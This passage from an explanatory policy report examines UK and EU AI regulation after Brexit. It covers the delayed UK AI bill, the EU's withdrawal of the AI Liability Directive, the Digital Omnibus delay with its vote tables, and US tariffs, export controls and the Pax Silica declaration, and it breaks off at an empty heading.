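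Breese also quotes John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can train models on material they own or have licensed. If they copy without permission, the owners could sue them, but they probably wouldn't be prosecuted. The law doesn't apply to training abroad. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

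Partly because of Brexit, British law on copying material to train AI is stricter for developers than EU law. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy material for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. Britain was leaving the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and chose not to adopt it, so its own exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research.

### Legislating through a cybersecurity bill

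Instead of an AI bill, ministers have added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says his speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

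Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that a week later the government tabled an amendment on cyber incidents involving AI, with detailed rules to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Miller, who runs AI agents at his own company, thought the clause too weak. He pointed out in *Cyber security* that the government could gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but that reporting a near miss would be voluntary.

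Both could be right, because a power can reach companies in any country and still apply only after something has gone wrong. But such a power would not replace pre-release testing. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments linked to statutory powers for UK AISI (Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*). In its November response to the human rights committee, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for the institute (Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*).

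On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure them through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a British AI law. The G20 leaders meet in November 2027 and the next general election is due by August 2029, so a government that waited for the summit would have less than two years to pass a bill. The principles would also need the agreement of an American administration that prefers voluntary schemes.

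### Exposed to Washington?

Brexit may have left Britain exposed to American pressure, and it did divide Europe on AI in some cases. The EU and the US drew up their shared AI vocabulary in the Trade and Technology Council, where Britain had no seat. In Paris the EU signed the declaration, while Britain sided with the US in not signing. As an EU member, Britain could still have refused to sign a non-binding text, but it would have faced more pressure to agree a common position beforehand.

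The evidence that Brexit left Britain more exposed to US policy changes is mixed. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the US from the latest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The block applied to all foreign testers, so EU membership wouldn't have protected Britain. UK AISI was testing frontier models again by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* credits the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. Lobbying a friendly US government may well have been easier for one country with close intelligence ties to the US than it would have been for the EU.

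One weakness in Britain's position was that it could only ask AI developers to cooperate. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, evaluate them and fine developers that refuse. Britain would have had the backing of these powers as an EU member. It could pass a similar law itself but has not. Even the EU's powers have limits. If the EU demanded something that the US had banned, a developer would have to disobey one of them.

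The delayed AI bill fits the idea of American pressure better, though that pressure is hard to separate from other causes. Ministers were also divided over copyright, wanted investment from American companies and had other legislation to pass. When asked whether safeguards at home were futile without the US, Narayan said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety needed it. Britain has not yet had to keep that promise in the face of serious American objections.

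### Free to build an institute?

Britain could have founded UK AISI and brought other governments together as an EU member, because member states keep responsibility for national security and can fund their own research. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025, belongs to the International Network alongside the EU, and hosted that year's summit. Britain did move earlier than the EU, as its taskforce began work before the EU had agreed the AI Act and nearly a year before the European AI Office existed, but EU law would not have prevented this. Britain's G20 presidency didn't depend on Brexit either, since Britain was a G20 member throughout its last two decades in the EU.

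Brexit allowed Britain to have a testing institute without regulating the companies whose models it tests. If Britain had stayed in the EU, the AI Act would have applied there directly, whatever its government thought. Developers may have been more willing to give UK AISI access to unreleased models because it couldn't fine them, and that probably helped it build expertise quickly. But developers can also withdraw this access, since the law doesn't require them to provide it.

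Britain also has some room to share information with both the EU and the US, though this is more continuity than a benefit of Brexit, since Britain was in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance while it was an EU member. The government wants the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so both European and American partners would qualify.

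### A digital partnership with the EU

At the second EU-UK summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, Burnham and the EU's leaders agreed to launch a digital partnership. They intend to launch it early in 2027. *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, by the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, quotes the relevant paragraph. The partnership's work "could cover" AI security and safety, quantum technology, secure connectivity, digital wallets and online safety, and it aims to bring existing cooperation "under a common structure".

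The structure of the UK-EU digital partnership is still undecided, according to ITPro's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, and the leaders promised to safeguard their "regulatory autonomy". The EU's existing digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada are non-binding. If the British one follows them, it won't give Britain a vote on the AI Act or exempt British companies from it, and a later government on either side could let it lapse. It could still give UK AISI and the European AI Office a regular channel for cooperation, and their evaluations would be the obvious place to start.

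The leaders made a firmer commitment on economic security and set up a dialogue covering export controls and leaks of sensitive technology. Where the two sides agree to cooperate on a supply chain, Britain "would ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures". The areas listed for such cooperation include emerging technologies. Britain would again follow EU decisions without a vote on them, but this time it would choose to do so for each supply chain.

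According to the Greek news site ot.gr, which cites the German agency DPA, the summit's main deals take effect only if the two sides agree within six months to cut British university fees for EU students. These deals cover food trade, carbon markets and young people's right to live abroad. The reports do not extend that condition to the digital partnership, but failure to agree on fees would make it harder to launch anything new.

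### European preference

The more immediate dispute is about who can sell to European governments. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would tighten the "sovereignty" rules for public purchases of cloud and AI services, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The proposal is largely a response to the dominance of American companies, but British companies also count as foreign suppliers.

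techUK estimates that the law could cost British companies around £20 billion in EU public contracts and wipe out nearly half of Britain's projected economic growth over five years. Both figures come from a body whose members would lose business, and the second looks high. Britain's economy is worth roughly £3 trillion a year. If it grows by about 1.5% a year, nearly half of five years' growth is roughly £100 billion a year by the end, several times the value of the lost contracts. An effect that large would need heavy knock-on losses in the rest of the economy.

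The EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement (TCA) gives British companies the right to bid for many EU public contracts. Excluding them could therefore lead to a legal dispute, although the EU could try to rely on security exceptions. The advisory groups under the treaty want a single definition of "European preference" to apply in all sectors, which would at least make the rules clearer for companies.

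The risk for AI cooperation is that each side trusts the other in testing but not in trade. A British company that couldn't sell AI services to a French ministry would have less reason to adopt European standards, and British ministers would find closer alignment harder to justify at home. techUK calls the proposal "an immediate test" of the openness the leaders promised at the summit. It also reports that the European Parliament's draft report would widen the law's scope. Britain can lobby the European Parliament and the member governments, which will settle the text, but it has no vote.

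## What did the 2024 European Parliament election change?

The June 2024 election moved the European Parliament to the right and gave its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), a new choice of partners. Since then the EU has dropped a planned law on claims for damage caused by AI and delayed parts of the AI Act. The new seat numbers explain little of either change, because the European Commission scrapped the planned law on its own and the three centre groups had enough votes to pass the delay without groups further right.

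### What Parliament can do about AI

The Commission proposes EU laws, and Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and national governments in the Council amend them. A law passes only when Parliament and the Council accept the same text. Parliament can't propose a law itself, though it can ask the Commission for one.

Most binding international agreements need Parliament's consent, but it votes only after negotiations end. In 2026 it consented to the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MEPs can warn the Commission's negotiators that they will refuse a bad deal, but they don't take part in the talks.

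MEPs can also demand explanations. Euronews reported in February 2025 that Parliament's Legal Affairs committee would ask the Commission why it wanted to drop the law on AI damage claims (Kroet, 2025). The answers depend on goodwill, because nobody has a legal duty to appear before a parliamentary committee (Elcano Royal Institute, *Europe after the elections*, 2024). Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but that takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and few MEPs would bring down 27 commissioners over one law.

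### A second majority

Parliament has 720 seats, so 361 votes make a majority of all its members. According to the European Parliament (2024), the EPP held 188 seats in July 2024, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) 136 and the liberal Renew Europe group 77. Together these three centre groups had 401 seats, 40 more than a majority. The three groups to the right of the EPP are the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) with 78 seats, Patriots for Europe with 84 and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN), whose largest member is Germany's AfD, with 25. If the EPP joined all three, they would have 375 votes, 14 more than a majority.

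Elcano Royal Institute's figures for April 2024, shortly before the election, allow a comparison with the previous Parliament.

| Possible majority | April 2024 (705 seats, 353 needed) | July 2024 (720 seats, 361 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D and Renew | 417 | 401 |
| EPP and the groups to its right | 294 | 375 |
| S&D, Renew, Greens and the Left | 349 | 312 |

In the old Parliament, both the right and the left needed Renew, in the middle, to form a majority. The left and Renew together were four seats short of a majority of all members, but most votes require only a majority of those cast, so they could win when a few opponents were absent or voted against their group. This helped pass a nature restoration law in February 2024, by 329 votes to 275. The same combination is now 49 seats short. The EPP has replaced Renew in the middle, and the Elcano Royal Institute concluded that no lasting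 majority was possible without it.

The EPP gains from being able to form a majority with parties to its right, even when it doesn't do so. Suppose the EPP wants to delay a duty on companies by two years and the S&D would accept six months. In the old Parliament, the S&D could refuse and look for votes on the left. Now, if the S&D refuses, the EPP can look for votes on the right and perhaps pass the full two years. The S&D might therefore accept 18 months in return for some safeguards, and the law would pass with an ordinary centre majority. Roll-call records can therefore show whether a law needed right-wing votes, but not whether the possibility of using them changed the text.

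This leverage has limits. The second majority has only 14 seats to spare and depends on ESN, the AfD's group, without which it falls to 350. Members also don't always vote with their group. Ursula von der Leyen won a second term as Commission president with 401 votes. The centre groups held 401 seats, but some of their members opposed her and Greens made up the difference. She needed only 360 votes because one seat was vacant (EPRS, *Size of political groups in the European Parliament*, 2024). The groups on the right also disagree about Russia and Ukraine, and the EPP still needs the S&D and Renew to pass the budget and keep von der Leyen in office.

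Still, the EPP has used its second option, which is to pass measures with the right. Genovese (2024), in *How centrist party pact enables European Parliament's new 'Venezuela majority'*, described this majority soon after the election. It is named after an early resolution on Venezuela. According to *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, the EPP has since used the same votes to weaken rules on corporate sustainability and deforestation and to toughen migration law. The centre majority still holds in about 85% of votes. The EPP can also lose, as it did in January 2026, when MEPs from the left, the Greens and the far right sent the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the EU's Court of Justice, with help from French and Polish EPP members.

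### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI systems. Someone who loses a job offer because of biased software usually has to prove that a company was at fault and that this caused the loss, which is hard without seeing how the software works. Under the directive, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Once the applicant had shown fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise.

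Parliament set the proposed AI Liability Directive aside until the AI Act had passed. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the German EPP member in charge of it, published a timetable with adoption planned for February 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). He opened a consultation on 3 February. Eight days later the Commission put the directive on its list of proposals to withdraw.

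The Commission said it was withdrawing the AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", and that it would consider another proposal or a different approach (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025)). LexisNexis reports that the directive was added to the list of proposals to withdraw at the last minute, after pressure from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. She later argued that it would have produced different rules in different member states (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). The commissioners approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025), and published it on 6 October.

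Parliament therefore never voted on the directive, and its members didn't divide neatly between left and right. Voss, from von der Leyen's political family, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", as Kroet (2025) reported the day after the announcement. In May 2025 the Internal Market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Voss might well have lost if he had carried on with the directive. Parliament or the Council could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but the judges would probably have upheld it as long as the Commission had given adequate reasons, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025).

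The election may have contributed indirectly, because it led to a new Commission term and Virkkunen joined the Commission. But von der Leyen had also led the Commission that proposed the directive.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. The EU separated the AI amendments from the rest and passed them quickly because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that many of the technical standards and guidelines that companies needed in order to comply were still unfinished. The package's changes to data protection and cybersecurity law remained under negotiation.

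Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards. MEPs preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. They also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, had prompted the ban.

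Parliament's negotiators on the digital omnibus came from the EPP and Renew, whereas its negotiators on the AI Act had come from the S&D and Renew. They reached a deal on 7 May with Cyprus, which chaired the Council at the time. On 2 June two committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament passed it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amended rules entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties were due to begin.

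| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The firm in Leeds that sells recruitment software to a bank in Dublin therefore has 16 more months to comply. Smaller companies also get simpler paperwork, and machinery makers no longer have to follow some duplicate rules. But the Omnibus also made parts of the AI Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans nudifier apps and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. It also gives the European AI Office power over some AI systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

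### Did the Omnibus need the right?

Parliament passed the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table shows how each group voted, based on *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) from HowTheyVote.eu, a site that compiles official voting records.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
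| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Only 33 of the votes in favour of the Omnibus came from the three groups to the right of the EPP. Without them it would have passed by 390 votes to 57. If all of those groups' MEPs who took part had voted against it, it would still have passed by 390 to 225. The three centre groups cast 338 votes in favour, so it would have passed by 338 to 293 even if everybody outside those three groups had opposed it.

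Most right-wing MEPs abstained because they wanted the changes to go further. According to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ECR complained that the changes did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots moved to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135. Some right-wing MEPs had been more favourable in March, when Parliament's position passed with 569 votes. At least 40 or so of those votes must have come from the right, because the centre, the Greens, the Left and the unaffiliated members had only about 525 MEPs between them.

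The Greens and the Left objected to reopening the AI Act and said that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The Greens had welcomed the ban on nudifier apps, however, and most of them voted for the result. France was the main exception among the big countries, as 57 of its 73 participating MEPs abstained. They included most of the French members of Renew and the Socialists (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*), so the centre was less united than the total suggests.

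If all the right-wing MEPs who took part in June had backed a looser text with the EPP, it would have passed by 342 votes to 312. Some S&D members may have accepted the delay to avoid something worse. But the more right-wing Parliament made the Commission's proposal somewhat stricter. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to make sure that their staff understood AI, and to have governments encourage it instead. MEPs insisted that companies take steps themselves, and the final law kept a weaker form of the duty. The ban on nudifier apps was also a priority for MEPs.

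The same Parliament behaved differently on environmental law. In November 2025 the EPP and the far right voted together twice in two weeks to weaken it, according to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *Far-right riding high in European Parliament* (2025). The laws they voted to weaken included the one requiring big companies to check their suppliers for environmental damage and abuse of workers. The EPP could presumably have tried the same on AI, and its reasons for not doing so aren't public. It may not have needed to, since the S&D and Renew had already accepted a delay.

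### Why the EU loosened its rules

If the right-wing votes didn't decide it, something else did. Four explanations are plausible, and they overlap.

The Commission's drive for competitiveness is the explanation that best fits both the AI amendments and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for von der Leyen that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape" at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* (2025) links the withdrawal to that campaign. The AI amendments were in the seventh of a series of simplification packages, most of which did not concern AI. Only the Commission can propose or withdraw a law, so it controlled the timing of both changes.

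The election contributed to this agenda. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that security and the economy dominated the campaign, and that von der Leyen put them first in the programme she presented to win Parliament's support. She might have done so anyway, because Europe would have had the Draghi report and a weak economy under the old Parliament too.

Member states and industry also wanted a delay. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, attributes the hurry to their doubts that companies and regulators would be ready. The problem was partly practical, which explains why the S&D and many Greens could vote for the delay. Some governments had also been wary of the AI Act before the election. France, Germany and Italy raised objections in 2023, and the Council, where governments vote, has as much say over EU laws as Parliament. According to *The Creeping Integration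 of Far-right Parties in Europe*, from the German research institute SWP, the far right has more influence through governments in the Council than through Parliament, so national elections may have mattered more than the European one.

The effect of American pressure is the hardest to assess. Vice-President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted its plan to withdraw the directive. The speech can hardly have caused the decision, since the plan must have been ready by then, but commissioners already knew the new administration's views. Verfassungsblog says American opposition may have had some influence, but that the directive's prospects were already poor. On 26 March 2026 MEPs voted on American tariffs and on the Omnibus at the same sitting (European Parliament, 2026), but that could be a coincidence of scheduling.

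The content of the Omnibus suggests that pleasing Washington wasn't its main aim. The American companies with the most at stake in the AI Act are the developers of frontier models, but the Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place and gave the AI Office more power over their developers. It did postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, but those also fall on thousands of European companies.

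### Closer to Washington?

The delay narrowed the practical gap between the EU and the US. Until December 2027, neither will have general rules in force for high-risk uses such as hiring, apart from those in some American states. But the EU's duties remain in law, and a company that sells in both markets still has to prepare for them. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the AI Act overregulates and wanted the EU to loosen it further. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time.

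Withdrawing the liability directive removed a possible source of conflict, because European courts could have used it to make American developers hand over technical documents. The EU's revised product liability directive, which now covers software, will still let people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so those claims depend on national law.

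Neither change gives American and European testers anything new to work on together. Both work on frontier models. The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office in that area, while the US institute's mission includes resisting "burdensome" foreign rules. The Office's added power might make it a more useful partner, since it could obtain information that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation can't. That power could also lead to more disputes over American companies.

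Digital sovereignty plans such as the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would limit foreign suppliers, could push the two further apart. MEPs had not settled their position on the Act by the EU-UK summit in November 2026. The EPP would have trouble passing such a law with the groups on its right, because the ECR is firmly pro-American and the Patriots want the EU to have less power. It would probably need votes from the S&D and Renew.

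American officials therefore can't assume that a more right-wing Parliament will take their side. British officials hoping to soften the same law face a similar problem. CEPS warns that the Commission now has to design its proposals without knowing which majority will decide on them, and foreign governments lobbying in Brussels have even less information.

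## How do trade disputes and export controls affect AI cooperation?

Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs, chips and access to American AI models to put pressure on the EU and the UK. The tariff threats mostly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, and there is little evidence that they extended to the AI Act. Export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, had a more direct effect. In June 2026 the US used them to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models, at first with no exception for allies.

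| Measure | Date | Binding? | The EU | The UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's chip rule | January to May 2025 | Yes, but withdrawn before companies had to comply | Ten members almost unrestricted, 17 under stricter limits | Almost unrestricted |
| EU-US joint statement on trade | 21 August 2025 | No | Promised to buy American AI chips | Not a party |
| Pax Silica Declaration on supply chains | December 2025 | No | Signed in June 2026 | Signed before the EU |
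| Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Yes, on Anthropic | Cut off from two models | Cut off from two models |
| San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technologies | 15 November 2026 | No | Had not signed by 16 November | Signed |

Both binding measures were restrictions that the US government imposed alone. The promises of access and cooperation had no legal force.

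### Tariffs against digital laws

In February 2025 Trump told his trade officials to consider tariffs on countries, including Britain, France and Italy, that tax the revenues of large technology companies. Britain takes 2% of what search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users, and American companies pay most of it. Trump also objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and its Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services.

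Trump and von der Leyen agreed the outline of a trade deal in July 2025. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) gives the details. The US capped its tariffs on European semiconductors at 15%, and the EU agreed to match American security requirements for sensitive technologies, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The US promised only to "endeavor" to make these exports easier once the security requirements were in place.

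The EU and the US committed to tackling "unjustified digital trade barriers" but named hardly any. The EU confirmed that it would not let telecoms companies charge websites for heavy use of their networks, and both sides agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. They didn't mention the EU's two platform laws, so each side could give its voters its own account of them.

Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against every country with digital taxes or digital regulations. This linked European rules on social media to the supply of AI hardware. The Commission still fined Google nearly €3 billion under competition law in September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in reply. In December the US trade representative's office named several European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that it might restrict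 if the EU didn't change course. The US also paused work on its Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain that month, so being outside the EU did not protect Britain from US trade pressure.

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law and founder of a campaign group, believes the pressure worked. In *How AI Will Reshape European Politics*, he describes an immediate "chilling effect" on the Commission departments that enforce the digital laws, and thinks officials have tactically delayed a decision against Google. He accepts that the EU has enforced its rules in some cases. He also expects the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to weaken Trump's position, but says it may be too early to tell whether EU leaders will use the opportunity. A new Congress may not help EU leaders much, since the threats came from the president and his officials.

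### Parliament and the trade deal

The joint statement isn't legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025), so the European Parliament had no vote on its passages about AI chips and digital trade. But the EU's promise to cut its tariffs on American industrial goods needed a law.

MEPs stopped work on the law twice in early 2026. In January, Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down many of his existing tariffs, and he announced replacements. MEPs approved their version in March, with conditions and an expiry date. Bloomberg's *EU Seeking to Ease Trade Strains With US and China* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump wanted the deal in place by 4 July and had threatened to raise tariffs, and that EU officials were meeting that day to try to finish the law. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told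 Agence Europe that month that he expected the EU to meet the deadline with a couple of weeks to spare.

None of these disputes was about AI, but the Commission relied on the same statement for Europe's access to advanced chips, so a quarrel over Greenland could have put that access at risk too. A weakness of putting AI into a broad trade deal is that officials who work well together on technology can lose their agreement because of a dispute they have no part in.

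### Was the AI Act on the table?

The public record doesn't show that the AI Act was ever a formal item in the trade talks. The joint statement doesn't mention the Act, and the Commission maintained that EU laws were not up for negotiation. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told EU ministers in November 2025 that they would have to rebalance their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium, but the disputes were mainly about the platform laws. Alemanno's account of American demands also focuses on those laws and on a planned Digital Fairness Act.

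The closest thing to confirmation came from an unnamed senior EU official, who told the Financial Times that same month that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This suggests the two sides discussed the Act while the Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, but it isn't evidence that the EU offered changes in return for lower tariffs.

A year later, the US proposed a working group on regulation that favours innovation, within its supply-chain initiative Pax Silica. The EU feared that Washington would use the group to press for changes to European rules, including those on AI, according to Key4biz's Italian report *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*, which draws on a draft seen by Euronews.

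American companies might also gain less than they expect from a weaker AI Act. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* attributes most of the often-cited compliance burden to the combined effect of data protection law, sector-specific rules and national policies, rather than to the Act.

### From a chip rule to separate deals

Companies need large numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models. The EU depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for the most advanced chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), so American export rules can limit what Europe builds.

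Biden issued a rule on these exports, known as the AI diffusion rule, in his last week in office. It divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced licences and caps, and rivals such as China could get almost none. Britain and ten EU members were in the first group, but the other 17, including Poland, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the second. A German company could have filled a data centre in Munich with American chips but would have had to apply for permission to do the same in Warsaw. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a study published in April 2026 with the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls the rule probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. EU leaders feared that it would undermine the single market, in which goods and services move freely between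 members.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened American industry but, according to the Atlantic Council, did not emphasise the effect on allies. It then began to decide access to chips country by country and company by company. For example, it agreed an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates, and in August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

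Poland was better off without the Biden rule, but its government could at least have planned around a written rule. The Atlantic Council found that Europeans could no longer tell whether American export controls served national security, revenue or industrial policy, and feared that Washington might change any of the controls in a deal with China. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that officials disagree both between and within the Commerce and State departments and the White House science office, with some wanting the world to build on American technology and others wanting to keep it from leaking.

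Some export controls are still tightening. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). European data centres with Chinese customers may have to check who is renting their machines.

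American pressure on the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of machines that print advanced chips, has lasted longer than any one administration. The first Trump administration restricted China's access to chip technology, Biden continued the policy, and Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exports of ASML's most advanced machines. Congress is now adding the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. The act would further limit ASML's sales of an older type of machine to China and the servicing of those already there. If it passes, a later president couldn't simply revoke it. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the act. RAND considers controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds research American chipmakers also rely on.

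### How the EU joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department set up in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members sign a short declaration, which the Lithuanian government has published as *Pax Silica Declaration*. In the text, which doesn't name China, they agree to cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technologies, and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

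The EU has been a member of Pax Silica since June 2026. The Atlantic Council study was correct in April that the EU was outside, although Sweden and Greece had joined on their own. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), a notice dated 25 June, confirms that the Commission signed on behalf of the EU. A Commission spokesman said a senior official had travelled to the US two days earlier to sign, with a mandate from the Council (Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026)).

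The member states bargained over that mandate. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France compared Pax Silica to an attempt to colonise Europe and thought it contradicted the Commission's own plans to depend less on foreign technology. Supporters replied that Europe can't make enough advanced chips alone and would do better to shape the group's rules from inside. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, France and others also wanted the Council to steer the EU's part in the group and feared that the US might divide the member states. The Commission promised to keep the Council informed and seek its guidance. It also recorded that the declaration isn't binding and doesn't affect the EU's "regulatory autonomy".

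The Commission joined the voluntary declaration on the understanding that the 2025 joint statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced semiconductors, and said it would ask the US to confirm this. However, the joint statement is also non-binding, and the US promised only to "endeavor" to provide that access.

In *Binding Without Debating* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Perugini objects that the European Parliament never debated the decision. A binding agreement on the same subjects would have needed its consent. Perugini thinks leaving could put a country at a disadvantage even though membership creates no legal duties, because the group plans a $250 million minerals fund and a training programme with Stanford University, and may treat countries outside it as less reliable partners. The argument is plausible, but the fund was still a proposal in July 2026 and no member had yet tested the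 effects of leaving.

### The AI partnership offer

In June 2026 the US also offered the EU a separate partnership on AI. Bloomberg saw the one-page draft, and the Bulgarian site Investor.bg carried its report. The draft gave few details, but covered research and development, regulation that supports innovation, joint work on investment, and the export of AI packages (infrastructure, software and tools sold together) to partner countries. Member states' ambassadors heard about the offer at a meeting that week. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that some governments were concerned the US might use it to promote its own AI industry.

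The opening of the draft matches Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* almost word for word, so the US seems to have offered many governments the same text. On 25 June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Estonia signed in its own name (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *the Pax Silica agreement is an opportunity to advance technology* (2026)). It is unclear whether the EU signed, because the Commission's notice that day covers only the supply-chain declaration. If the EU didn't sign, the French worry about the US dividing the member states had some basis.

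Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said at the meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The EU would be unlikely to agree that its own law takes that approach.

### The San Francisco Declaration

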